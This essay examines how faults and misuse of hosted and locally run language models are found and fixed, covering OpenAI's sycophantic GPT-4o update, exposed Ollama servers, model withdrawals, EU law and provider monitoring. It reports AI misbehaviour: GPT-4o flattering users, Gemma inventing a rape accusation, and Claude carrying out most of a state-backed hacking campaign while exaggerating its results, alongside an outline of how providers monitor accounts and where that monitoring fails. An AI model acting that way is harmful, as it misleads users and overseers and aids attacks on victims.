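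However, more exposure to a faulty model doesn't always mean more harm. A phone with a faulty summarizer might show its owner one wrong headline a month, while someone who spends an evening asking a sycophantic chatbot whether to stop taking their medication could come to serious harm within a day.

### When the update is the problem

OpenAI's ability to update its model quickly let it remove the bad version, but had also let it push that version to its users in about a day. People who liked the previous version couldn't refuse the change. Many wouldn't have known about it, since OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance. OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year.

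Testing didn't stop the sycophantic update either. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Releasing an update to a few people first helps only if the company measures the thing that has gone wrong. OpenAI did measure user approval, but that was part of the cause, because the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them.

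Slow installation gives some protection against a bad update. At the rate in the example above, only about 10% of the 100 million devices would install an update in its first three days. If the vendor noticed a fault by then and stopped offering the update, the remaining 90 million would never get it. The 10 million that had installed it would have to wait for a repair, but people who install one update within three days will probably install the next one quickly too.

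A local model also stays the same until someone updates it. Suppose a clinic has checked 500 summaries of hospital letters and knows that its model sometimes mixes up left and right, so staff can look out for that mistake. If the model runs on a provider's server, the provider can replace it overnight. The new model may be better, but the clinic's checks no longer apply, and the clinic might not know that anything has changed.

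On an iPhone, the update that changes the model also carries security fixes. iOS 26.4 alone fixed dozens of flaws, some of which could have let an app read private data. An owner who turns down the update to keep a familiar model stays exposed to all of them.

### Faster ways to deliver a fix

Vendors can avoid much of the delay by separating the AI feature from the operating system. The table below continues the example of 100 million devices, again with made-up but plausible numbers.

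| Type of fix | Days to release | Half of remaining devices get it every | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system update | 30 | 20 days | 59 days |
| Separate model file | 14 | 5 days | 21 days |
| New guardrail model or word list | 5 | 2 days | 8 days |
| Remote switch | 2 | 12 hours | 3 days |

A separate model file saves time because the vendor only has to test the model, and the phone can download it overnight without a restart. Google distributes Gemini Nano this way on Android, and Chrome also updates its copy in the background. If the phone keeps the previous file for a few days, as Android's system app does, it could in principle return to that version without another download. The main obstacle is file size, since many phones would wait for Wi-Fi before downloading even a small model.

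A guardrail model is smaller than the main model, and a list of forbidden words is smaller still, so a vendor can send out updates to them more often. They work well against problems a filter can recognize, such as instructions for making a weapon, but they would have done little about the false BBC headlines. "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" reads like an ordinary news headline. To catch the error, a filter would have to compare the summary with the original alerts, which is nearly as hard as writing the summary correctly.

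A remote switch is the quickest option. The phone regularly fetches a small settings file from the vendor and turns off any feature the file marks as off. Apple suspended its news summaries through an operating system update, which suggests that it had no remote switch for them or chose not to use it. If Apple had used one on the day the BBC complained, most phones would have stopped summarizing news before Christmas, and most of the false alerts of January 3 would not have appeared.

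OpenAI's quickest remedy was a new system prompt. A vendor that keeps its phone model's instructions in a small separate file could replace them in much the same way.

None of these fixes work on a phone that stays offline, and a switch can only turn a feature off. That is acceptable for summaries of news headlines, but less so for someone with poor eyesight who relies on message summaries. Faster updates also give up some of the stability that makes local models attractive. If a vendor can replace the model on every phone within a day, a bad replacement spreads about as fast as OpenAI's did, and the owner has about as little say in it.

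### Phones past their support period

After the vendor stops supporting a phone, the phone's language model will keep producing summaries, with whatever faults the last version had, until the phone stops working or the owner turns the feature off. Without further updates, the model is in much the same position as one that someone downloaded themselves, which never had an update channel.

It's hard to say when an iPhone stops getting fixes. Apple doesn't publish which versions of iOS still get security fixes, according to a developer's post on its forum, *Supported iOS versions 12, 15, 16, 18, 26?*. Apple does fix some older versions. In March 2026 it released iOS 18.7.7, and on April 1 it offered that update to more devices to protect them from a set of web attacks. The fixes had first shipped in 2025, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 18.7.7 and iPadOS 18.7.7* (2026),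 so some phones had gone without them for months. Apple may be less willing to update older versions for a model that only summarizes badly.

For now, few phones with a built-in language model are old enough to have stopped getting updates. iOS 26.4 still supported the iPhone 11, which was more than six years old. If Apple supports the first iPhones with Apple Intelligence, released in 2023, for a similar period, they should get updates until about the end of the decade. On Android, Bayton's *Android versions* lists Android 13 as past its end of support, and more than four in ten active devices run that version or an older one. Hardly any of those can run Gemini Nano. The problem will grow as today's expensive phones are resold with their models still on them.

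Before support ends, a vendor could send a final update that removes the features it no longer wants to be responsible for, or it could keep the ability to disable features remotely after it stops releasing new models. Either would protect people from old faults by taking away features they paid for. The owner could also move to a hosted model, if they are willing to send it private documents such as hospital letters.

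## Models that people download and run themselves

Anyone who runs a downloaded model has to keep both the weights and the program that runs them up to date. The program gets new versions like other software, but the weights have no update channel. If either is faulty, repairing it depends on the owner, who may never hear about the fault.

### Ollama machines open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting makes it accept requests from other machines, so someone can use a laptop to access the model on their desktop. Unless a firewall blocks outside connections, this change can also expose the model to the whole internet. Ollama doesn't require a password, so anyone who finds the machine can use the model.

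The security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for such machines over 293 days. *Silent Brothers*, which SentinelOne's research team, SentinelLABS, published in January 2026, reports 175,108 of them in 130 countries. China had a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026), and the United States, Germany and France also had many.

Far fewer machines were open at any one time. More than a third were seen only once, while about 23,000 accounted for three quarters of all sightings. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate scan, run daily for a year up to February 2026, that found 152,137 addresses in total but only about 13,000 on an average day. Internet providers also reassign home addresses, so one computer can be counted several times. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) reports about 300,000 exposed servers, which is hard to reconcile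 with the daily scans.

It isn't clear how many of these machines are personal devices. In one classification, SentinelOne placed 56% on telecom networks, which include home internet providers. In another, it placed 32% on telecom or home networks and 32% with large cloud companies. The machines that stay online for months seem to be mostly rented servers. Xu and colleagues found that ten cloud and hosting companies accounted for 47% of all daily sightings. So a good part of this "local" AI runs on servers that developers rented and may have forgotten about.

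Just over 48% of the machines in the SentinelOne survey reported that they support tool calling, which lets a model search files, run code or contact other services. SentinelOne considers open machines with tools the most serious risk it found, because a stranger could ask the model for private documents that the owner has connected to it. The share of machines where this could happen is probably below 48%, because Ollama reports whether a model supports tools, not whether anyone has connected them. Many of the models are also weak. The most common one in the daily scans had 135 million parameters, less than half the size of one of Apple's guardrail models.

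A more ordinary loss is computing time, since the owner pays for the electricity or the server while a stranger uses the model. The Hacker News describes a criminal service that looked for open machines, tested the quality of their answers and sold access at a discount. The security company GreyNoise set up decoy AI servers and recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Most seem to have been reconnaissance.

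A cloud company can shut down a server it rents out, but nobody has similar power over a computer in someone's house. SentinelOne could not tell what kind of network about 16 to 19% of the machines it examined were on.

### Flaws in Ollama and how few owners fixed them

Security researchers have published many flaws in Ollama. These are among the most serious.

| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Reported to Ollama | Fixed |
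|---|---|---|---|
| "Probllama" | Take control of the computer | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| "Bleeding Llama" | Read the program's memory, including conversations and access keys | February 2, 2026 | Late February 2026 |
| Two flaws in the Windows updater | Install a program that starts at every login | January 27, 2026 | May 11, 2026, in the source code |

The Bleeding Llama flaw in Ollama compromises privacy, the main reason for running a model at home. If someone has just asked their own machine to summarize a hospital letter, the text may still be in the program's memory, where an attacker who can reach the machine could read it. Ollama fixed the flaw in about three weeks, but few people would have known to update quickly. *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* (Hartmann, 2026) notes that the release notes for the fixed version didn't mention security. The flaw didn't get an official identification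 number until April 28, so for two months the tools that companies use to find outdated software had no number to search for.

Probllama has the longest record. *Ollama Critical Flaw in Open-Source AI Server Affects 1,000 Vulnerable Instances* (Apostol, 2024) reported that over 1,000 exposed machines still lacked the fix in June 2024, about a month after it came out. Some 20 months later, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) still found roughly 1,000 vulnerable machines among the 12,269 it could reach. In the daily scans, the share of machines running a version older than the fix rose slightly over the year, from 7.9% to 9.3%.

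Xu and colleagues also measured how often owners update. For each of five fixes, they listed the addresses running an older version on the day the fix came out, or on the first day of their version data if the fix was already out. They checked the same addresses again in February 2026. Depending on the fix, 0.4% to 2.9% had upgraded, 30% to 65% had disappeared, and the rest were still running an old version. Even the most recent fix had been out for about two months. If owners had updated as quickly as iPhones install small updates, roughly 80% would have had it by then.

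In those two months, the share of machines without the most recent fix fell from 61% to 41%, almost entirely because old machines went offline and new ones arrived with newer versions. Someone looking only at the totals could have mistaken this for owners patching their software.

Ollama users may be better about updating than the scans suggest. The scans count an owner who upgrades and gets a new address at the same time as having disappeared. Some of the machines that seem stuck on an old version may be decoys, since looking vulnerable makes a decoy more attractive to attackers. The scans also only detect machines left open, so they probably overrepresent the least careful owners. Someone using Ollama's desktop app on a laptop gets updates automatically by default.

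In early 2026, though, Ollama's automatic updater on Windows didn't check that a downloaded update came from Ollama, so someone who controlled the user's connection could have sent a different program. Striga, the security company that found the flaw, wrote to Ollama's security address in January and never got a reply, according to Help Net Security's *Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*. CERT Polska (2026), Poland's national computer security team, published a warning on April 29. The maintainers fixed the source code on May 11, but Hartmann found that a day later no release contained the fix. Until one did, the advice to users was to turn off automatic downloads, which also meant they would no longer receive fixes automatically.

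Ollama could also reduce the damage by requiring a password. LeakIX lists requests for one going back to October 2023, and in September 2024 the founder turned down working code for it. He thinks people who open Ollama to a network should put separate software in front of it to check who is connecting, which protects only those who do. LeakIX points to MongoDB, a database program that once had similarly open defaults. In January 2017, attackers wiped more than 27,000 MongoDB databases and demanded ransoms, and its makers later changed the defaults. A similar change to Ollama would protect new installations but not existing ones that nobody updates. Notices from the ten largest hosting companies to their customers would probably help those more.

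### WizardLM-2, withdrawn after a missed test

Updating Ollama does not fix a fault in the model it runs. In April 2024, a team at Microsoft Research Asia published WizardLM-2, a set of open-weight models, and Microsoft deleted it within hours. Android Authority reported that the team said it had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, which checks for problems such as hateful or violent output. Microsoft requires its Deployment Safety Board to approve a model before anyone publishes it, according to a news report quoted by Slashdot.

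Several people downloaded the model in those few hours and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, which concluded that the model could effectively never be removed from the internet. Commercial services had copies too, including OctoAI, which ran open models for paying customers and had put WizardLM-2 on its servers almost as soon as it appeared. OctoAI kept offering the model and published its own toxicity test results.

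Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because it had not been tested for toxicity, not because anyone had shown it to be more toxic than similar models. It was a further-trained version of Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral had already published, so its release probably added little danger. However, the result would have been the same if the test had found a severe problem. The withdrawal also removed the announcement and the official download page, where users would have looked for a warning or a corrected version.

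### Gemma, withdrawn from one website

At the end of October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wrote to Google's chief executive to complain that the company's Gemma model had defamed her. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model had described an accusation by a state trooper during an election campaign. No such accusation existed, and the model had also given the wrong year for the campaign. Its links to supposed news articles led to error pages or unrelated stories. Blackburn told Google to shut the model down until the company could control it.

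Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models in a browser. Google said it had built Gemma for developers and that non-developers had been using it there to ask factual questions. It kept Gemma available to developers through its programming interface and left the weights up for download.

People who used Gemma through AI Studio lost access, but developers whose apps sent requests to Google's servers were unaffected, as was anyone who had the weights on their own computer. Those local copies could still generate the same false accusation, because Google had made the model harder to reach without changing the model itself.

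That may have been a sensible response to this fault. Small models often invent facts, and the harm is greater when a member of the public mistakes the answer for a search result than when a developer sees it while testing. A false answer on a Google website also looks like a statement by Google. But the weights stayed available and Google never tried to recall them, so the incident shows little about how well a recall would have worked.

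### Why a recall fails once copies exist

Model weights are harder to recall than cars. A carmaker can usually trace owners through registration records, but the publisher of a model may know how many times it was downloaded and usually doesn't know who has it now. The weights are also easy to copy. People compress them, train them further, rename them or build them into products, and someone who uses the result may not know which model is inside.

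How much a partial recall helps depends on what is wrong with the model. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model that drops the word "not" from test results. If a warning persuades 99% of them to delete it, 100 copies remain, and about 99% of the harm is prevented. Suppose instead that the model gives useful help with a serious crime. The 100 people who keep it probably include the ones who wanted it for that purpose, and any of them can upload it again, so deleting 99% of the copies might prevent almost none of the harm.

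A recall works best for accidental harm, because users, like the publisher, want to replace the faulty model. But they still have to hear about the recall, and programs like Ollama don't notify them when a model they've already downloaded has a known fault.

### What a publisher can still do

Four measures remain once the weights are out, and a publisher can combine them.

- **Stop distribution.** Taking down the official page prevents many casual downloads, and sites like Hugging Face can remove copies too. This matters more than it may seem, because most people download a model from the first place they find. It does little against someone determined, as WizardLM-2 showed.
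- **Warn.** A notice on the model's page costs almost nothing and reaches people who are about to download it. It works better if the page stays up after the files are gone.
- **Release a successor.** This is the nearest thing to a patch, and a better model attracts users without anyone having to order them to switch. The old one fades slowly, though. Meta replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but Xu and colleagues still found plain Llama 3 on exposed machines on nearly every day of their scans, in 2025 and early 2026.
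- **Change the license.** New terms can bind companies that have lawyers and something to lose. They generally apply only to new versions, and someone running a model in private can ignore them.

Google has less legal control over Gemma 4 than over its earlier Gemma models. The terms for the earlier models reserved a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" if Google believed someone was breaking them. Google had no technical way to do this on other people's computers, but it could have gone to court. Gemma 4 has an Apache license, which grants its copyright permissions irrevocably, so Google can't legally withdraw them from people who already have the model, even if it generates defamatory text.

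The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that newer licenses from some Chinese developers require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that built its product on an older version of a model under generous terms can keep using that version, but may have to pay for improvements.

### What the law asks

In the European Union, two laws matter most here, one for the model and one for the program.

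Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has had the power to enforce this since August 2, 2026, and a provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's definitions, which were written for AI systems rather than models, withdrawal means stopping further supply, and recall means getting the product back or disabling its use. A hosted provider can do both quickly, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only stop supplying it, because it has no way to retrieve or disable the copies people have already downloaded. It is unclear how the Commission would treat a publisher that had tried in good faith to comply.

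The Act also exempts providers of open-source models from writing technical documentation, unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This number is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens in the training text. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 7.2 × 10²³, about a fourteenth of the threshold. Even a 40-billion-parameter model, about the largest that fits on a gaming card, would stay below the threshold if trained on the same text. The strictest duties therefore don't apply to most models that people run at home, although the Commission can still request a model's withdrawal.

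The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. It applies in stages:

- Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.
- From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must also supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. They must have a contact address for reports of flaws and a policy for dealing with them. Where it makes sense, security updates must install automatically by default, and users must be able to opt out.

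Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Foundations and other organizations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties and don't face fines. Ollama's position is less clear. The program is free, but the company behind it also sells access to hosted models, and the Act counts software as commercial if the maker uses it to earn money from other services. If the authorities agree that this rule covers Ollama, never answering messages sent to its security address would become a legal problem for the company in December 2027. A file of weights on its own is harder to classify, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are mostly numbers.

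None of these duties fall on home users. The law can require that a fix be available and install automatically by default. This would help with ordinary desktop computers, but it wouldn't do much about a forgotten server that has run the same version for two years.

The United States has mostly acted through government purchasing. A July 2026 order from the Department of Homeland Security, published that October, requires civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove those they have. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek's technology, and that agencies can ask for exceptions. This kind of recall doesn't need the publisher's help because it goes through the users, but it reaches only users the government can give orders to. Udinmwen's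 *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (2026) points out that private computers are unaffected and that finding the third-party products is a major challenge.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on competition with China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove. They argue that models will be harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside another product. Replacing a model can take months of work.

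The comparison is right about finding the copies but less convincing about the cost. Replacing a model doesn't involve work on towers. It takes months because a company has to test whether the new model does the same job, which it would also have to do if a hosted provider retired its model. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would be useful wherever a model comes from, since a hospital could use the list to check whether any of its software contains a model with a known fault.

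Another option is to act before a model's weights are published. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control once weights are public but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

### The case for access that nobody can revoke

Many users download a model because nobody can take it back.

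One benefit of downloading a model is that users can keep it after its developer withdraws it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT overnight, and so many people objected that it brought the model back for paying users within days. The clinic with its 500 checked summaries could keep using a downloaded model as long as it had a computer that could run it, and could test a replacement before switching. It would still have to update the software that runs the model, but a newer version of Ollama can usually run the same old weights.

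Running a downloaded model also makes users less dependent on its vendor. A hosted provider can raise its prices, close an account, go bankrupt or leave a country. Help Net Security says people use Ollama partly to avoid API costs, usage limits and the need for an internet connection. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it did, a company that relied on a Chinese hosted service could lose access, while one that had downloaded the weights would keep its current model and lose only future versions.

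The same protection applies to political pressure. Blackburn's complaint about Gemma was factually well founded. But a politician could also complain about a model that gives an accurate but embarrassing answer, and the company might find it easiest to give in. Copies that people had already downloaded would still give that answer.

Outside researchers also have reasons to run models themselves. They can repeat an experiment years later only if the model hasn't changed, and many experiments require the weights, such as testing how compression affects a model's refusals. SentinelOne, after cataloging 175,000 open machines, still says that open weights allow research and flexibility that hosted services can't match. OctoAI could run the test that Microsoft had missed on WizardLM-2 only because Microsoft hadn't managed to delete every copy of the model.

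These arguments are strongest for models whose worst likely fault is a wrong or offensive answer, which describes most models that run on home computers today. Those models will get more capable, and a publisher can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so the publisher has to judge its dangers correctly before release. If a model could give real help with a serious attack, the benefit to a clinic or a researcher would have to be very large to justify releasing it, and a hosted version could provide much of that benefit.

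## An espionage campaign on Claude and the misuse no provider sees

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered by monitoring its own servers that hackers were using Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write software and run commands, against roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers.

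People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work in between. At its peak the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, faster than a person could type them. Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

The investigation took another ten days. Anthropic closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and worked with the authorities. It didn't publish how many accounts it closed or name the organizations or authorities it told. The public heard about the campaign in November.

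Monitoring didn't stop the group from breaking into a handful of its targets. At one technology company, the group had Claude search the databases and sort the stolen data by its value as intelligence. Claude worked on the campaign in sessions spanning several days, but Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed. Closing the accounts couldn't bring back stolen data, and Anthropic found signs that the group had given other teams its access to the breached systems. Those teams could have carried on without Claude. The most useful thing Anthropic could do for the organizations already breached was to warn them so they could look for the intruders.

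Claude also exaggerated what it had found and reported passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results. A smaller model on a home computer would presumably make more of these mistakes, which gives attackers a reason to use a provider's model even though the provider may be watching.

### How provider monitoring works

Providers keep the details of their monitoring private, since attackers would like to know them too, but the main parts are no secret.

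Monitoring starts with the account, for which the provider usually has an email address or phone number, perhaps a payment card, and a record of where the user connects from. Any of these details may be false, but they still help link requests from the same person. Classifiers, often small models much like guardrail models, check the requests themselves for signs of abuse.

Providers often can't tell from one request whether a user means harm. A company that asks Claude to look for weaknesses in its own server may type much the same thing as someone attacking that server. Providers therefore also look for patterns over time and across accounts, such as 40 new accounts sending nearly identical messages. When software flags something, employees can read the conversations and decide whether to close the account. In rare cases they also tell the police.

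| Part of monitoring | Vendor-managed local model | User-installed model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment records | The vendor may know who owns the device, but not what they ask | Gone |
| Classifiers on requests | Can block a request on the device, usually without telling the vendor | Gone, unless the user adds one |
| Patterns across accounts | Gone | Gone |
| Human review | Gone, unless a user sends in a report | Gone |
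| Bans | The vendor could disable the model, but wouldn't know for whom | Gone |
| Referral to police | Gone | Gone |

Running a downloaded model on a rented server is less anonymous than running it on a personal device, because the hosting company knows who pays for the server. However, the company doesn't normally read what people ask the model.

Other people may still notice the results of misuse, wherever the attacker's model runs. A company's security staff can spot an intruder, a bank can stop a suspicious transfer, and a phone can warn its owner about a scam call. But these defenses usually detect an attack only once it reaches a victim, while a provider can sometimes see the preparations.

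### What providers found in 2026

Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It banned more accounts than this, but only these had enough detail for a thorough assessment, according to GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026).

Providers sometimes catch an operation early. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to fill about 70 fake news websites. The agency had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages by the time Anthropic removed its account, but hardly any real readers had responded to them.

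In another case, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organizations and think tanks. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. The campaign ran for a month on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a hosted model and identify the account to bill. When a key is stolen, the provider's identity and payment records point to the victim of the theft. The provider can still detect unusual requests, but it takes longer to identify the sender.

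Anthropic also depends on outsiders to find misuse. It found a Russian propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic could then check the tip against the account's conversations with Claude.

A hosted provider can also cut off malware that depends on its model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that sends Gemini a description of the victim's screen and uses the answer to decide where to tap. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. The shutdown may not have been permanent, since the operators can remotely give the program new keys, but it forced them to get new ones.

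OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case involving models the company couldn't monitor. In October 2025, a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same person asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

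The person's other reports described a much larger effort against critics of the Chinese government, with 300 operators in one province alone. According to one, the teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and it heard about these local models only because someone involved had also used ChatGPT to edit the reports.

### PromptLock, a false alarm about a real possibility

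In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock (ESET, 2025). Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to unlock them. PromptLock used Ollama to run gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Ordinary ransomware contains finished attack code, but PromptLock contained written instructions that the model used to write the code as the program ran.

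ESET hadn't seen PromptLock in any real attack. It had found copies on VirusTotal, a website where people upload files for virus scanners to check. Researchers at New York University had uploaded their prototype there during routine testing without marking it as academic work, and it didn't function outside the laboratory, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* says ESET learned of this two days after announcing PromptLock. ESET added a note on September 3 but still calls PromptLock the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

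So PromptLock shows that criminals could use local models, but it isn't evidence that they do. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) reports that open models produced working parts of ransomware and could keep an attack going without a person's help. OpenAI couldn't have stopped such a program the way Google acted against PROMPTSPY, because gpt-oss-20b doesn't need OpenAI's servers.

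The design has practical drawbacks for an attacker. A model with 20 billion parameters takes up about 10 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which is more than many office computers can spare. The attacker could run the model on a separate server instead, but defenders might find that server and get it shut down. Security software might also notice ransomware by its behavior, since any program that starts encrypting thousands of files is suspicious, whether a person or a model wrote its code. Raz and colleagues recorded such signs to help people build defenses.

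The mix-up also shows how hard it is to trace misuse of a local model. Specialists who had the program itself still mistook a university project for the work of criminals. If the program had used a hosted model, the provider could have looked up the account.

### Criminals on other people's Ollama machines

The best evidence from 2026 of criminals using self-hosted models comes from Ollama machines that their owners had left open to the internet.

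On June 12, an attacker connected to an exposed Ollama server and used its model to run an automated hacking tool for about eight and a half hours. The tool reconnected two days later. Sysdig (2026), a cloud security company, could see into the server and captured the attacker's whole framework. In a similar attack that Sysdig documented in May, the model ran somewhere else, and the company saw what the AI agent did to the victim's systems but not its reasoning.

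In March, Zenity Labs also recorded someone connecting an exposed Ollama machine to HexStrike AI, a set of more than 150 security tools that a model can operate by itself. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that attackers have built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal passwords and mine cryptocurrency.

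The criminals in these cases used other people's computers, and researchers noticed because some of those computers were being monitored. Someone who runs a model on their own gaming PC has no reason to use a monitored one. None of these reports shows a criminal running a model on their own computer, although that would be the simplest way to avoid a provider.

The July attack known as JADEPUFFER is harder to classify, because it would count as misuse of a local model only if investigators could establish that the model ran on the hacker's own hardware. Sysdig considers it the first documented case of ransomware in which a language model ran the whole extortion operation. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) says a single hacker used AI agents to write the attack code, steal data and negotiate with the victim.

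Some evidence also suggests that criminals still prefer hosted models. A service called Xanthorox, sold on criminal marketplaces, advertised itself as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI". Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. The sellers evidently thought that customers wanted a model nobody was watching, but they used commercial models, probably because those were better or easier to run.

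That preference may not last. In December 2025, SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* predicted that the most capable ransomware groups would turn to self-hosted open models to avoid providers' restrictions. As open-weight models catch up with the leading hosted ones at hacking, criminals give up less capability by switching.

### Why few recorded cases don't mean little misuse

Public reports describe far more misuse of hosted models than of local ones. Much of that difference would exist even if both kinds of misuse were equally common, because providers monitor how people use hosted models.

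Suppose that 1,000 people misuse hosted models and another 1,000 misuse models on their own computers. The detection rates below are made up.

| | Hosted models | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| People misusing them | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that someone discovers and reports a case | 30% | 1% |
| Recorded cases | 300 | 10 |

Local models account for half of the misuse in this example but only about 3% of the recorded cases. Someone who compared the recorded totals would conclude that hosted misuse was 30 times as common as local misuse.

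Dividing the number of recorded cases by the chance of detecting one would correct for this, but nobody knows that chance for local models. If it's 10%, then 10 recorded cases imply about 100 people misusing them. If it's 0.1%, they imply about 10,000. Even a record with no local cases would be only weak evidence that such misuse is rare. If 1,000 people misused local models and each had a 0.1% chance of being caught, there would be a 37% chance of catching nobody.

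We can't tell from the count how common local misuse is. The number of account bans for hosted models overstates the number of attackers, because one attacker may go through dozens of accounts. Providers also choose which cases to publish and tend to pick the striking ones.

A better estimate would start from the victims, because investigators can find stolen data or a malicious program regardless of where the model ran. But it's then difficult to identify the model. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a previously unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. It was highly confident that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw, partly because the code had textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score. It didn't believe the model was Gemini, but the criminals could have used another company's hosted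 model or one they had downloaded, so the case can't go in either column of the table. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and may have prevented the attack, even though it didn't know which model the criminals had used.

For now, the stronger reason to think that a lot of serious misuse still happens on hosted models is the effort criminals put into getting access to them. Anthropic describes brokers and resellers who trade in stolen keys and accounts. They would make much less money if models that are free to download worked as well.

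### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in western Canada, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, killed five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then killed herself, DW reported. About 25 other people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

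OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. It found the account through automated tools and human investigators, according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the conversations described gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. They decided against it. Seek Your Sounds reported that OpenAI's rule at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company judged that the account didn't meet it.

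The monitoring therefore worked, eight months before the attack, but OpenAI's response was much less useful. A ban can end a scam that depends on ChatGPT, but this person was dangerous because she might use a gun, and she didn't need ChatGPT for that. The ban also prevented OpenAI from seeing any later messages from that account, including any that might have met the company's threshold. Nobody knows whether a police visit in June would have prevented the shooting. But if she had typed the same things into a model on her own computer, no company would have had anything to report.

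OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It had also met provincial officials the day after the shooting for a previously planned meeting, but the province says OpenAI didn't mention the account. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company to Ottawa and demanded new safety measures, as Cheng and Jones reported for Reuters. By February 26, OpenAI said that policy changes it had already made would have sent the messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

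### Should providers tell the police more often?

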